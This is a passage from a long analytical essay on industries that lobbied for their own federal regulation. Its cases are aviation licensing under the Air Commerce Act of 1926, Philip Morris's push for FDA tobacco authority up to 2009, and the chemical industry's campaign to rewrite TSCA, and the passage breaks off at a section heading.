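The industry also asked the government to mark and light air routes and to provide emergency landing fields. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, later explained that no company would build these for itself because they "would be open to all competitors without payment". This is Olson's collective action problem, and it makes the industry's enthusiasm for federal control less surprising, since a firm that accepted inspection would get beacons and weather reports in return.

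### The requests of 1921

Johnson dates the first organised request to June 1921, when more than fifty executives of airlines and of aircraft and engine makers, together with pilots, petitioned President Warren Harding for federal leadership in developing aviation. The request was general, but it became more specific in July, when Hoover called the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, the Aero Club of America, the Society of Automotive Engineers and the National Aircraft Underwriters Association to his office. In his notes for the meeting, he proposed an inspection service and pilot licensing so that flying would not get "into bad repute because of its development as a stunt".

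That December, Hoover called aviation the "only industry that favors having itself regulated" in a letter to a congressman who wanted a comment for a speech. Aviation may not have been the only one, since grocers had paid for a draft food law in 1879.

The petition came four years and eleven months before the Act. Senator James Wadsworth of New York had a bill for a Bureau of Civil Aeronautics under discussion by September 1921, according to Aviation Week (1921). The wait is only a few months shorter if counted from his bill.

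### Bills that died in the House

On 13 February 1922 the Senate passed a bill to create the bureau inside the Commerce Department, but the House did not. Senators had revised the bill so often, and similar bills had circulated under so many names, that the trade press complained of confusion. In January 1923 Representative Samuel Winslow introduced a broader Civil Aeronautics Act, which Aviation Week (1923) described as comprehensive federal legislation, but it also failed. TIME's *The Senate* records that the Senate then passed another Wadsworth bill for the same bureau, apparently in 1924. The House did not pass that bill either. Johnson names four other legislators who introduced aviation bills in these years, none of which became law.

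The Senate had twice approved roughly what the industry wanted, but the bills stalled in the House. It is harder to say exactly who stopped them. Downs blames "indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness" in general, and says Hoover mishandled the drafting of one important bill and alienated influential congressmen, some of whom already saw his plans as a grab for power.

The industry did not campaign well. Manufacturers distrusted each other and competed for a few orders, and the aviation lobby often could not agree on common action. Its members had little money to spend on politics and no public demand to point to. Johnson, following the aviation historian Nick Komons, thinks this is why Congress felt free to ignore them.

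Some members of Congress also distrusted the manufacturers. The government had spent heavily on aircraft during the war with little result, and investigators were still looking into an alleged "aviation trust". Representative John Nelson of Wisconsin charged that such a trust was behind Hoover's efforts. This suspicion probably made delay easier, but the manufacturers never had to make concessions to overcome it, and the House eventually passed a stronger bill than the Senate's while the suspicion persisted.

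### Who should govern flying

In April 1921, two months before the executives' petition, a committee that Hoover helped to organise recommended that the Commerce Department regulate civil flying and that the Army, Navy and Post Office keep their own air services. The committee included members from the Army, the Navy, the Post Office, the Commerce Department and the Smithsonian Institution, along with some civilians.

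Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, a celebrated wartime airman, was campaigning for an air force independent of the Army. His allies in Congress wanted one cabinet department to run all aviation, civil and military, and Representative Charles Curry introduced a bill to create it. If Curry's plan had a chance, a small bureau in the Commerce Department could look like a waste of time or a way to block it.

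A related question was whether the military or civilians should control civil aviation in the meantime. Even the 1921 committee expected commercial flying to be unimportant for some years, and thought the Army and Navy "may bear the brunt of aviation at present". The War Department was already laying out air routes. Many people also valued civil aviation mainly as a reserve of pilots and factories for the next war, so a debate about licensing commercial pilots could easily turn into an argument about national defence.

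Downs writes that neither chamber could form a standing committee on aviation because the committees that already handled parts of the subject wanted to keep them. This is much stronger evidence of a fight over jurisdiction than anything in the history of the food law, but it concerns Congress in general and does not prove that a particular chair blocked the Wadsworth or Winslow bill to protect his committee's jurisdiction.

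In 1924 the House set up a select committee under Florian Lampert of Wisconsin to investigate the air services and the supposed trust. One member, Frank Reid, was a close friend of Mitchell's and later defended him at his court martial. The committee collected six volumes of testimony, and by 1925 many people expected it to recommend a single department for all aviation.

### MacCracken and Hoover supply the expertise

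By then Congress had enough information about how to regulate flying. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime Army flight instructor, did much of the legal work. He served on the American Bar Association's committee on aviation law from 1920 to 1926 and became its chairman. He helped draft the law that would regulate airlines, but he was hardly neutral. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's short history *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, he helped to organise an air mail company, National Air Transport, in 1925 and was its general counsel. Congress seems to have accepted his dual role with little objection.

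In May 1925 Hoover set up a joint study between his department and the American Engineering Council. It compiled what was already known about civil aviation and proposed a government policy. According to Downs, the study found nothing new, but it recommended that Congress start legislating because no first law would be perfect. Hoover's favourite comparison was with shipping, where the federal government had long inspected ships and maintained lighthouses while cities built the docks. He wanted the federal government to do the same for aircraft and leave airports to local governments.

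Engineers had meanwhile written a voluntary safety code with the Bureau of Standards and the main aeronautical groups. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* notes that the code covered traffic rules and the qualifications of airmen. Congress had workable technical standards as well as draft bills, so a lack of expertise can explain little of the delay, at least in its last year.

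### What the Morrow Board added

In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii. Mitchell publicly accused the administration of criminal neglect. Coolidge had him court-martialled, and appointed a board to study all of aviation before the Lampert Committee could report.

The chairman was Dwight Morrow, a partner at the bank J. P. Morgan and a college friend of the president, who said he knew little about aviation. The other eight members included William Durand, a leading aeronautical engineer, and Howard Coffin, who had run wartime aircraft production. The most useful appointments may have been Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut and Representative James Parker of New York, who later sponsored the civil aviation bills in their chambers. Parker sat on the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, which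 handled the House version.

The board heard 99 witnesses, about half of them fliers, and reported in December. It wanted the Commerce Department to regulate civil aviation and the military to stay out of it, which was essentially what Hoover's committee had recommended in 1921. The board's value was mostly political, because Coolidge now had a unanimous report from respectable people and could reject Mitchell's plan without appearing to neglect aviation.

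The board opposed an independent air force, but it did offer the military fliers other changes. It proposed renaming the Army Air Service the Air Corps, creating assistant secretaries for aviation in the War and Navy Departments, and improving pay and promotion. Congress then passed three aviation bills that session, which TIME's *National Affairs* described as mainly following the board's advice. Two were military bills that authorised five-year programmes of aircraft purchases, which Coolidge and Congress never fully funded. Still, the fliers now had their own bills, so the civil bill no longer had to settle their grievances.

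The board's importance can be overstated, because a civil bill might well have passed on the strength of the Lampert Committee's report alone. That report came out two weeks after the board's and was much less radical than Coolidge had feared. Most of its findings matched the board's, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, and although it still favoured a unified military establishment, it agreed with the board about civil aviation. But in September nobody knew what the committee would conclude, and without the board, Mitchell's supporters would have gone unanswered that autumn.

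### Flights within one state

By Downs's account, Bingham's bill was the first the Senate passed in that Congress, on 14 December 1925. It was short and avoided an argument over states' rights by covering only interstate and international flying. The debate had little to do with military aviation. TIME's *Chairman Wadsworth* remarked on the silence of Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee and had sponsored the earlier civil bills.

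In the House, Parker replaced the bill's text with a new version, much of it written by MacCracken. It covered all flying, including flights within a single state, and added criminal penalties. Aviation Week (1926) called these "drastic changes" and also printed the opinions of pilots who opposed regulation. Governors and local officials had pressed for the states to license pilots. The constitutional objection had also been raised against the food law. Congress could regulate commerce between the states, but a flight that began and ended in Ohio was arguably for Ohio to regulate. Other members worried about the cost of airports, the Commerce Secretary's powers, and whether landowners owned the air above their property.

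Coolidge had by then called congressional leaders to the White House, which was unusual for him, and told them he wanted only the board's recommendations. Mitchell's supporters reintroduced the Curry bill, but the opposition Parker's side expected never appeared. The House easily passed Parker's bill on 12 April 1926.

The two chambers still had to agree on a text, so they asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics for advice. Durand, who had just served on the Morrow Board, chaired the subcommittee that took up the question. The subcommittee advised against federal control of flights within a state, reasoning that it was unnecessary for promoting interstate commerce. This avoided the question of whether Congress had the power to control those flights. As Downs points out, it also ignored the practical danger of licensed and unlicensed aircraft flying in the same airspace.

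The negotiators partly corrected this. Only pilots and aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce would need federal certificates, but everyone would have to obey federal traffic rules. The negotiators also dropped criminal penalties for ordinary violations and strengthened the civil ones. Both chambers approved the compromise on 13 May, and Coolidge signed it a week later.

### What the Act required

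The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine airmen (a term that included mechanics) and write traffic rules. He could demand the design calculations for new aircraft, but could also accept inspection reports from the manufacturers' own qualified employees. Anyone who lost or failed to get a certificate could demand a public hearing within 20 days. Most violations carried a civil penalty of $500, and the government could seize the aircraft to collect it. The Secretary also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes.

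The licensing rules covered only some barnstormers. Under the Act, flying an aircraft to another place to do business there counted as commerce, so a pilot who crossed a state line to sell rides in the next town needed certificates. A pilot who sold rides in only one state had to obey only the traffic rules. The Act also did not give the airlines everything they wanted, because it did not expressly override state licensing laws.

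The Air Commerce Act also gave established firms little protection from competition. The Secretary could build beacons and emergency fields along the airways but could not grant anyone an exclusive right to use them. The Act did not give airlines the control over entry that Stigler described. The valuable favours were the mail contracts, which the Post Office awarded under a separate law.

Licensing began quickly. MacCracken took office as the first Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Aeronautics on 11 August 1926. After many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers and the military, his first regulations took effect on 31 December. Existing pilots, mechanics and owners had until 1 March 1927 to apply for licences, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. MacCracken extended the deadline to 1 May, and applicants could keep flying until July while they waited.

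The Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, received the first aircraft type certificate on 29 March 1927. MacCracken himself received the first pilot's licence on 6 April, after Orville Wright and Charles Lindbergh had declined it. Commercial pilots had to pass written and flying tests and show a minimum number of solo hours. Private pilots also took tests but at first needed no solo hours. The branch had certified nine aircraft types by the end of June 1927 and 170 two years later.

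### The industry or the president

Coolidge signed the Act "at the urging of aviation industry leaders" (FAA 2012), but they had been urging legislation since 1921, and the House had let the earlier bills die. Komons gives much of the credit for the law's passage in 1926 to Coolidge's political skill, and calls the Act perhaps the only real legislative achievement of his presidency. Downs agrees, and thinks Hoover has received too much of the praise.

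The strongest argument for crediting Coolidge is timing. He signed the law within about eight months of appointing the Morrow Board, after three earlier attempts at legislation had failed. He feared that Congress would create an expensive air department, and the manufacturers' modest proposal was a convenient alternative. Their wishes had little to do with his reasons. The board adopted a plan that Hoover's department and the industry had kept in circulation for four years, and Parker's bill used MacCracken's language. Without that work, Coolidge would have had much less to offer Congress as an alternative to an air department.

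The Kelly Act, which Congress passed in February 1925, had also made the industry harder to ignore. It let the Post Office hire private companies to carry air mail. Railways had complained that the government's air mail service was taking their business, and the Post Office had shown that aircraft could carry mail across the country on a schedule. Steady mail revenue attracted serious investors, including Henry Ford. But the act contained no safety rules, so unlicensed pilots would fly government mail in uninspected aircraft. Varney Air Lines, a forerunner of United, began its contract service on 6 April 1926, six days before the House vote.

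Downs himself writes that the Kelly Act made some kind of federal regulation inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with giving Coolidge most of the credit. Congress would probably have licensed the mail carriers within a few years whoever was president. Without Coolidge and the board, Congress might have taken longer or put the carriers under a department that also ran the air force.

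## Cigarettes and the Food and Drug Administration, 2000 to 2009

In March 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette company, was one of five manufacturers that had sued to get that result, but soon afterwards the company announced that it wanted Congress to regulate tobacco. Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in June 2009, a little over nine years after the ruling.

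The agency had claimed this authority in 1996, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* explains that the court disagreed because federal law keeps drugs and medical devices off the market unless they are safe and effective, and no cigarette could pass that test. The FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, which Congress had never intended.

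The cigarette companies had accepted limited FDA regulation once before, in a June 1997 deal to settle lawsuits by the states. They agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for protection from many future suits. The deal needed an act of Congress, but Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out raised the cost to $516 billion and offered less legal protection. The companies spent $40 million on advertising against the bill, and it died in the Senate in June 1998. Counting from 1997 would make the delay 12 years, but the companies were then asking mainly for relief from lawsuits and accepted regulation in exchange.

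### What Philip Morris would accept

In 2000 Philip Morris asked for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation and gave few details. In March 2001 it published a white paper with specific proposals, and by then its lawyers had also drafted model legislation. The company accepted rules on ingredient disclosure, sales to minors and advertising that children would see. It wanted the FDA to set criteria for selling less risky cigarettes, but to judge those cigarettes by their benefit to individual smokers, even if they led fewer people to quit.

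The table sets the company's position in 2001, as described by McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, beside the terms of the 2009 Act, as listed by Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*

| Subject | Philip Morris in 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | The FDA must not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
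| Other harmful ingredients | The FDA may remove them if the taste stays much the same | The FDA may order their reduction or removal |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Advertising seen mostly by adults | No new limits | The FDA may restrict it |
| State rules on advertising | Federal law should continue to block them | States may regulate marketing |

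Philip Morris got the nicotine provision it wanted, and the Act also bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring a prescription for them. The company lost on most of the other points but still endorsed the bill.

The condition Philip Morris defended hardest in 2000 was keeping its protection under a 1965 law, which the white paper did not list as a condition. The law stopped states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as barring some kinds of lawsuit against the companies. When the staff of Senator Bill Frist of Tennessee drafted a bill that would have repealed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them that Philip Morris would "do everything in our power to kill this bill".

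### The company's internal documents

The cigarette industry is one of very few that have had to publish their private reasons for wanting a law. Its internal papers became public after the companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. McDaniel and Malone searched the Philip Morris collection and retrieved more than 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant. Most date from 2000 and 2001. At the time of the search, the collection held only 115 documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so the study is much better evidence about why the company first asked for a law than about the compromise it later accepted.

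The company said publicly that it wanted predictable rules. Before elaborating, it paid for 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and in an internal memo the company then chose "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages. The explanation may still have been true, but the testing gives some reason to doubt it.

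Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a larger plan for Philip Morris to be regarded as a normal, legitimate company. Its bad reputation was hurting the share price, its political influence and staff morale. A company poll that month found that 50% of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, and that this fell to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

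Lawsuits were another reason to support regulation. Landman, a writer critical of the industry, describes a 1998 paper in which the company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation so that adults could go on assuming the risks of smoking, with the government keeping consumers informed of them. Glantz and colleagues interpret this as a plan to shift liability away from the company.

Later document studies also place the change of direction before the Supreme Court ruling. After heavy legal losses and a collapse in its public standing, Philip Morris told a Senate committee in October 1997 that it would stop debating addiction outside court, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (2018). In a 1999 presentation, the company called it "desirable to work with regulators" on the science of less harmful cigarettes, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence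 the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* (2013). The company was still fighting the FDA in court at the time.

McDaniel and Malone do not report any plan by Philip Morris to use the law to burden smaller competitors, but the company did find their opposition useful. It publicly called them obstructionists, while one of its lawyers told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the bill would then look less like a favour to the tobacco industry.

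The documents also show that the company misled people about its role. In June 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with a House bill by Tom Davis of Virginia and did not back it. But the company's public relations firm appears to have written Davis's talking points, an opinion article and a letter asking colleagues to cosponsor the bill.

### Distrust and the first bills, 2001 to 2004

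Philip Morris ran the campaign without waiting for other companies to share the cost. In three months its field teams met representatives of 650 organisations, and it mailed a newsletter on the subject to 130,000 tobacco farmers. Under the collective action explanation, a bill should advance once a dominant firm takes up the campaign for it, but none of the FDA tobacco bills in the Congress of 2001–02 got past introduction.

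Congress had enough expertise to draft a bill. Frist had supplied a workable text for the McCain bill in 1998 by adapting existing law on drugs and devices, and Senator Edward Kennedy reused it almost unchanged in 2002. The obstacle was a dispute over how much power to give the FDA. Philip Morris supported the bills by Frist and Davis, which barred the agency from making cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption". The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids saw this as a loophole. If smoking fell even slightly after the FDA changed an ingredient, a company could cite the fall as proof that cigarettes had become unpalatable.

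Suspicion of the industry explains this period fairly well. People who normally favoured regulation opposed the bills that Philip Morris liked because they thought the text gave the FDA too little authority. Senate talks on a compromise broke down in October 2003 over the same complaint.

The talks resumed early in 2004, and on 20 May Kennedy, Davis, Senator Mike DeWine and Representative Henry Waxman introduced the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It required FDA approval for words such as "light" and "mild", which Philip Morris had wanted to keep. Both the company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids announced "enthusiastic" support. On 15 July the Senate voted 78 to 15 to attach the bill to a corporate tax bill.

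CancerNetwork reported that this was the first time either chamber had voted to give the FDA power over tobacco. But the House had passed no such provision, and its negotiators rejected the Senate's in early October. In *Tobacco Industry Wins, Kids Lose*, a statement for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Corr (2004) complained that some members from tobacco states had voted down an extra $2 billion for their own farmers to defeat it. The tax bill became law with a $10 billion payment to tobacco farmers and no regulation of cigarettes. The Senate passed the regulation again by unanimous consent as a separate bill, but the House took no action. Tobacco-state members now had most of the money their farmers wanted, so they presumably had less reason to bargain.

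McDaniel and Malone thought that Philip Morris, with its connections in Congress, probably knew the provision would not survive. If so, the company could endorse a strict bill without risk to itself. Their suspicion was reasonable in 2005, but it is weaker now because the company still supported the legislation in 2009, when passage was very likely.

### Five more years

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in March 2005, and Congress took no action on it for two years. After Democrats won both chambers in the 2006 elections, a Senate committee approved the bill 13 to 8 in August 2007, and a House committee approved it 38 to 12 in April 2008. The House passed it 326 to 102 that July.

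President George W. Bush's administration strongly opposed the bill. The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, feared that people would smoke more if they thought the government had made cigarettes safer. In one of Philip Morris's own polls, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. The full Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

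Barack Obama's administration supported the bill, which became law within four months of its reintroduction in March 2009. ProPublica's *H.R.1256* lists 164 Democratic and 15 Republican cosponsors. The House passed the bill on 2 April by 298 to 112, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate passed its own version on 11 June by 79 to 17, and the House accepted that version the next day by 307 to 97, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Congress Approves Tobacco Regulation Bill* (2009). Obama signed it on 22 June.

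The last five years of delay, from 2004 to 2009, came mainly from a House and a White House that would not let the bill through. Persuading senators had little to do with it, since the Senate majority for the bill was almost the same size in 2004 as in 2009. Distrust of Philip Morris doesn't explain much of the delay either, because the main health groups were already on the company's side. Philip Morris had counted on its Republican allies in Congress to pass a mild law, but they never did, and a Democratic Congress later passed a stricter one.

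### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

The strongest opposition within the industry came from R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, both large companies but smaller than Philip Morris. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Advertising limits make it harder for any brand to take customers from the leader. The Act also exempted products already on sale by 15 February 2007 from the premarket approval that new ones might need. Glantz and colleagues concede that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo.

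In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) offer a general model of why a large firm might favour strict rules. In the model, a few very productive firms and many less productive ones sell competing brands. All of them must meet the same regulation, which can raise the cost of each unit sold or raise fixed costs, such as testing and paperwork, which a firm pays however much it sells.

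If only unit costs rise, every firm's prices rise in proportion and profits stay the same, so nobody has a reason to lobby for the rule. A higher fixed cost drives out the least productive firms, whose customers then turn to the survivors. In a simplified version of the model, a firm's profit is

profit = F × (S/S₀ − 1)

where F is the fixed cost, S is the firm's sales and S₀ is the sales of the smallest firm that can survive. Raising F also raises S₀. A firm gains on balance if S/S₀ is greater than κ/(κ − σ + 1), where σ measures how easily consumers switch brands, and a higher κ means that firms are more alike.

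Suppose σ is 4 and κ is 6, so any firm with more than twice the sales of the smallest survivor gains when the fixed cost rises. The fixed cost is $10 million, and a firm keeps a quarter of its sales to cover that cost and its profit, so the smallest possible survivor sells $40 million. A new rule raises the fixed cost to $11 million, and enough firms close that each survivor's sales grow by about 5%. The profit of a firm that sold $400 million rises from $90 million to about $94 million. The profit of a firm that sold $60 million falls from $5 million to about $4.7 million. A firm that sold $41 million can no longer cover its costs and closes.

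The model fits the tobacco dispute in broad terms but not the cigarette market. It assumes that no single firm is big enough to affect overall prices, which is implausible for Philip Morris. Firms in the model also don't choose how much to spend on lobbying. Instead, the government gives more weight to the profits of either large or small firms, so the model can predict which side a company will take but not how long Congress will take to act.

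To test the model, Macedoni and Weinberger used the reports that American companies must file on their lobbying. They sorted about 3,000 reports by hand as supporting stricter rules, opposing them or taking no clear position, then trained a program to sort the rest. Larger companies were more likely to support regulation, especially in concentrated industries. In the 2024 draft's preferred estimate, however, a company with ten times the sales of another is only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. The program also put about 97% of the reports with a clear position under "support", compared with 79% in the hand-sorted set, so it may have missed a lot of opposition.

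The later version, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), uses more than 20,000 reports and finds a much larger effect. In their summary, they say that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the likelihood of support by 12 percentage points. This estimate compares companies with similar amounts of capital, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier version. They also checked whether large companies support rules in order to shape them, signal quality or improve their reputations, and found that the effect of size remained. These results describe companies on average, so the documents are better evidence about Philip Morris itself. Those documents mostly concern its reputation and the lawsuits.

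### The split among health groups

By September 2004, 537 groups had endorsed the bill, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Urge Congress to Include FDA Tobacco Authority* (2004). Other tobacco control advocates thought working alongside Philip Morris was a serious mistake. Ruth Malone, one of the two researchers who had studied the company's documents, said in UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) that "caution is warranted" with any bill the company found palatable.

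The critics had reason to suspect that Philip Morris's support for regulation was strategic. In the mid-1990s the company began Project Sunrise, a long-term plan to restore its reputation. PR Watch's *The Untold Story* reports that the plan included dividing the company's opponents, and argues that its support for FDA regulation was dividing them. After the 2004 bill failed, a Philip Morris executive publicly boasted of having "partnered" with the health groups, which wrote to demand that the company stop using the word.

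Supporters argued that the bill would "protect kids and save lives" (quoted in Givel 2005), and that could be true even though Philip Morris backed the bill out of self-interest. The Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the government, concluded in 2007 that large and lasting reductions in smoking would require stronger federal regulation. Some of Philip Morris's likely gains from the bill also would not have harmed smokers' health. People would not smoke more if the company took sales from Reynolds, and they would probably smoke less if weaker competition raised cigarette prices.

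This reply is weaker when applied to the company's reputation, since a more respectable Philip Morris might sell more cigarettes. Apart from the question of motives, Glantz and colleagues also objected that earlier compromises had backfired. For example, the 1970 deal that took cigarette advertisements off television also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run, which were having more effect than the advertisements.

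They also thought the health groups had settled for too little. The sponsors had negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. By June 2009 Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, and an appeals court had just upheld a ruling that the cigarette companies had broken the racketeering law. The Senate passed the bill with 19 more votes than were needed to end a filibuster, so a stricter version might well have passed. But after so many failures, the sponsors understandably did not want to renegotiate a bill that finally had the votes.

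### What has happened since 2009

The Act has not produced the Marlboro monopoly that critics predicted. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, had roughly half of the American cigarette market when the law passed. The market became more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, but that merger combined the bill's two main opponents into one larger competitor to Philip Morris. Market shares alone cannot show how much of Philip Morris's position is due to the law.

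Glantz and colleagues were right to expect years of lawsuits. In 2011 the FDA chose nine graphic warnings to cover the top half of each pack, front and back. Cigarette companies sued on free speech grounds, and an appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency issued 11 new ones in 2020, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that further litigation had postponed them again by December 2022, more than 13 years after the Act called for them. Philip Morris's chief executive had mentioned the company's "First Amendment reservations" in the letter endorsing the bill.

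*New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), a post on a tobacco control blog, predicted that the law would act as an FDA "stamp of approval". The Act tries to prevent this by forbidding companies to suggest to consumers that the agency endorses their products. But it lets them apply to market a product as less risky than cigarettes or as exposing users to fewer toxins. Philip Morris had wanted the law to distinguish between these two claims. The post predicted that consumers would take even a claim of lower exposure to mean a health benefit.

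That route is now in use. In October 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered whether the agency should renew its permission for such claims on five IQOS products, which heat tobacco instead of burning it (FDA 2025, briefing for the meeting). The applicant belongs to Philip Morris International, which became a separate company in 2008, while the American cigarette business stayed with Altria, the former parent company (Tobacco Tactics, *Philip Morris International*). That December, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sent the agency joint comments on the renewal (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Comments to FDA on IQOS MRTP renewal*, 2025).

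## Industrial chemicals, 2009 to 2016

Chemical manufacturers cared much more about protection from state law than Philip Morris did, which had wanted it as one condition among several. On 4 August 2009 their trade body, the American Chemistry Council, asked Congress to rewrite the Toxic Substances Control Act, the 1976 law on industrial chemicals. President Barack Obama signed the new version on 22 June 2016, just under seven years later and about eleven years after the first reform bills in 2005. By 2015 both parties supported a stronger law, and the hardest remaining question was how it would affect the states' own rules.

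### A law that restricted five chemicals

The 1976 act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but the agency had to do most of the work of proving the risk. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to show they were safe. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to find either that the chemical might be dangerous or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were heavily exposed. A testing rule took two to ten years.

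In *Chemical Regulation*, testimony on behalf of Congress's auditors, Stephenson (2009) reported that in 33 years the EPA had required tests on only about 200 chemicals and had restricted five existing ones. The agency had spent ten years on a rule to phase out nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of that rule for lack of "substantial evidence", and by 2009 the EPA had not completed another ban or limit on an existing chemical.

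### What the manufacturers asked for

By 2009, weak federal regulation was costing chemical companies business. In *It's Time to Modernize TSCA* (2011), the council's president, Cal Dooley, told a Senate subcommittee that people had lost confidence in the federal system. He blamed this for lawsuits, for shoppers and retailers dropping products, and for "ill-conceived state and local laws" that banned or restricted chemicals. A chemical can cross several state lines before it ends up in a finished product, so one state's ban can affect manufacturers far away.

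European rules had also reduced the extra cost of a stricter American law. Since 2007 the European Union had been phasing in a law that made companies supply safety data on their chemicals. Firms that sold there had to produce much of the data a stricter American law might require, and the council wanted the EPA to use it.

The council made its request in ten principles, beginning with "Chemicals should be safe for their intended use." Under them, the EPA would review the most worrying chemicals first and finish by set deadlines. It could order tests without first proving a risk, and could impose controls up to a ban. Executives from Dow and Albemarle joined Dooley at the launch, according to EPOnline's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009). The principles were more specific than a call for "clear rules", but they were not a bill. They left out preemption, although Dooley's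 testimony 18 months later argued at length for a "uniform national market".

Denison (2009), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), was pleased that the council now admitted problems it had long denied. But he objected to testing only priority chemicals, because nobody knew enough about the others to say testing them could wait. EDF and its allies wanted basic data on every chemical.

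### The bills of 2011 to 2014

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Safe Chemicals Act on 14 April 2011. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee approved a revised version on 25 July 2012, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The council had been critical of the bill. Denison (2012), in *The new Safe Chemicals Act fulfills every detail of ACC's 10 Principles*, compared the revised bill with the principles and concluded that it gave the industry everything it had publicly asked for. This is the best evidence in the case that the request was insincere, but it is not conclusive, because the principles were loose enough for both a strict bill and a mild one to satisfy them. A bill could also have met all ten and left every state law in force, which would not have solved the problem Dooley described.

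Lautenberg reintroduced the bill in April 2013. On 22 May he introduced a different bill, the Chemical Safety Improvement Act, with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later. EDF's *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* describes the compromise as a "political breakthrough" that still needed significant changes. Representative John Shimkus of Illinois released a House draft in February 2014 and a revised one in April, but neither chamber passed a reform bill in that Congress.

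Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, replaced Lautenberg as Vitter's partner on the bill. On 10 March 2015 the two senators introduced a new version, named after Lautenberg, with seven other Democrats and eight other Republicans as original cosponsors.

### Why preemption was hard to settle

The 1976 act already displaced some state law. Once the EPA restricted a chemical, a state generally could not keep a different rule against the same risk, though it could still ban most uses of the chemical. This had little effect because the EPA restricted few chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* notes that the agency's rules had displaced few state or local requirements. A more active EPA would therefore displace more state law even if Congress did not change the preemption section.

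Manufacturers wanted EPA decisions to bind every state, even when the agency decided that a chemical needed no restriction. Otherwise they might supply the data, pay the review fees, and win approval, only to have a large state ban the product anyway.

States, by contrast, worried that a federal ceiling would replace laws that worked with promises from an agency with a very poor record. They had begun regulating chemicals largely because the EPA did not. In 2016, the attorneys general of 12 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate committees while the two chambers were negotiating the final text.

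Environmental groups disagreed about the Udall–Vitter bill. EDF supported it as a solid compromise, but the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) thought it was still worse than the existing law. In *Toxic Chemicals Bill Seriously Flawed; Its Shortcomings Must Be Addressed* (2015), an NRDC lawyer warned that "a lax Environmental Protection Agency" could use the bill to clear hundreds of controversial chemicals with little review. If those decisions also bound the states, nobody could correct them until a new administration took over the EPA.

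Timing made the bargain harder, because states could lose their powers the day the law took effect, while federal protection would arrive over decades. Suppose, for illustration, that states want to restrict 100 chemicals and the EPA can finish five reviews a year. If Congress displaced all state rules at once, 75 of the chemicals would have no state or federal restrictions after five years. If each state rule lasted until the EPA finished reviewing that chemical, the public would stay protected, but manufacturers would have a single national decision on only 25 chemicals after five years.

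Both main bills in 2015 took the second approach and displaced state law one chemical at a time. Of the two, only the Senate bill barred new state restrictions while the EPA was still assessing a chemical, which could take years. Barbara Boxer of California championed a rival Senate bill that removed the preemption section.

### Who wrote the bill

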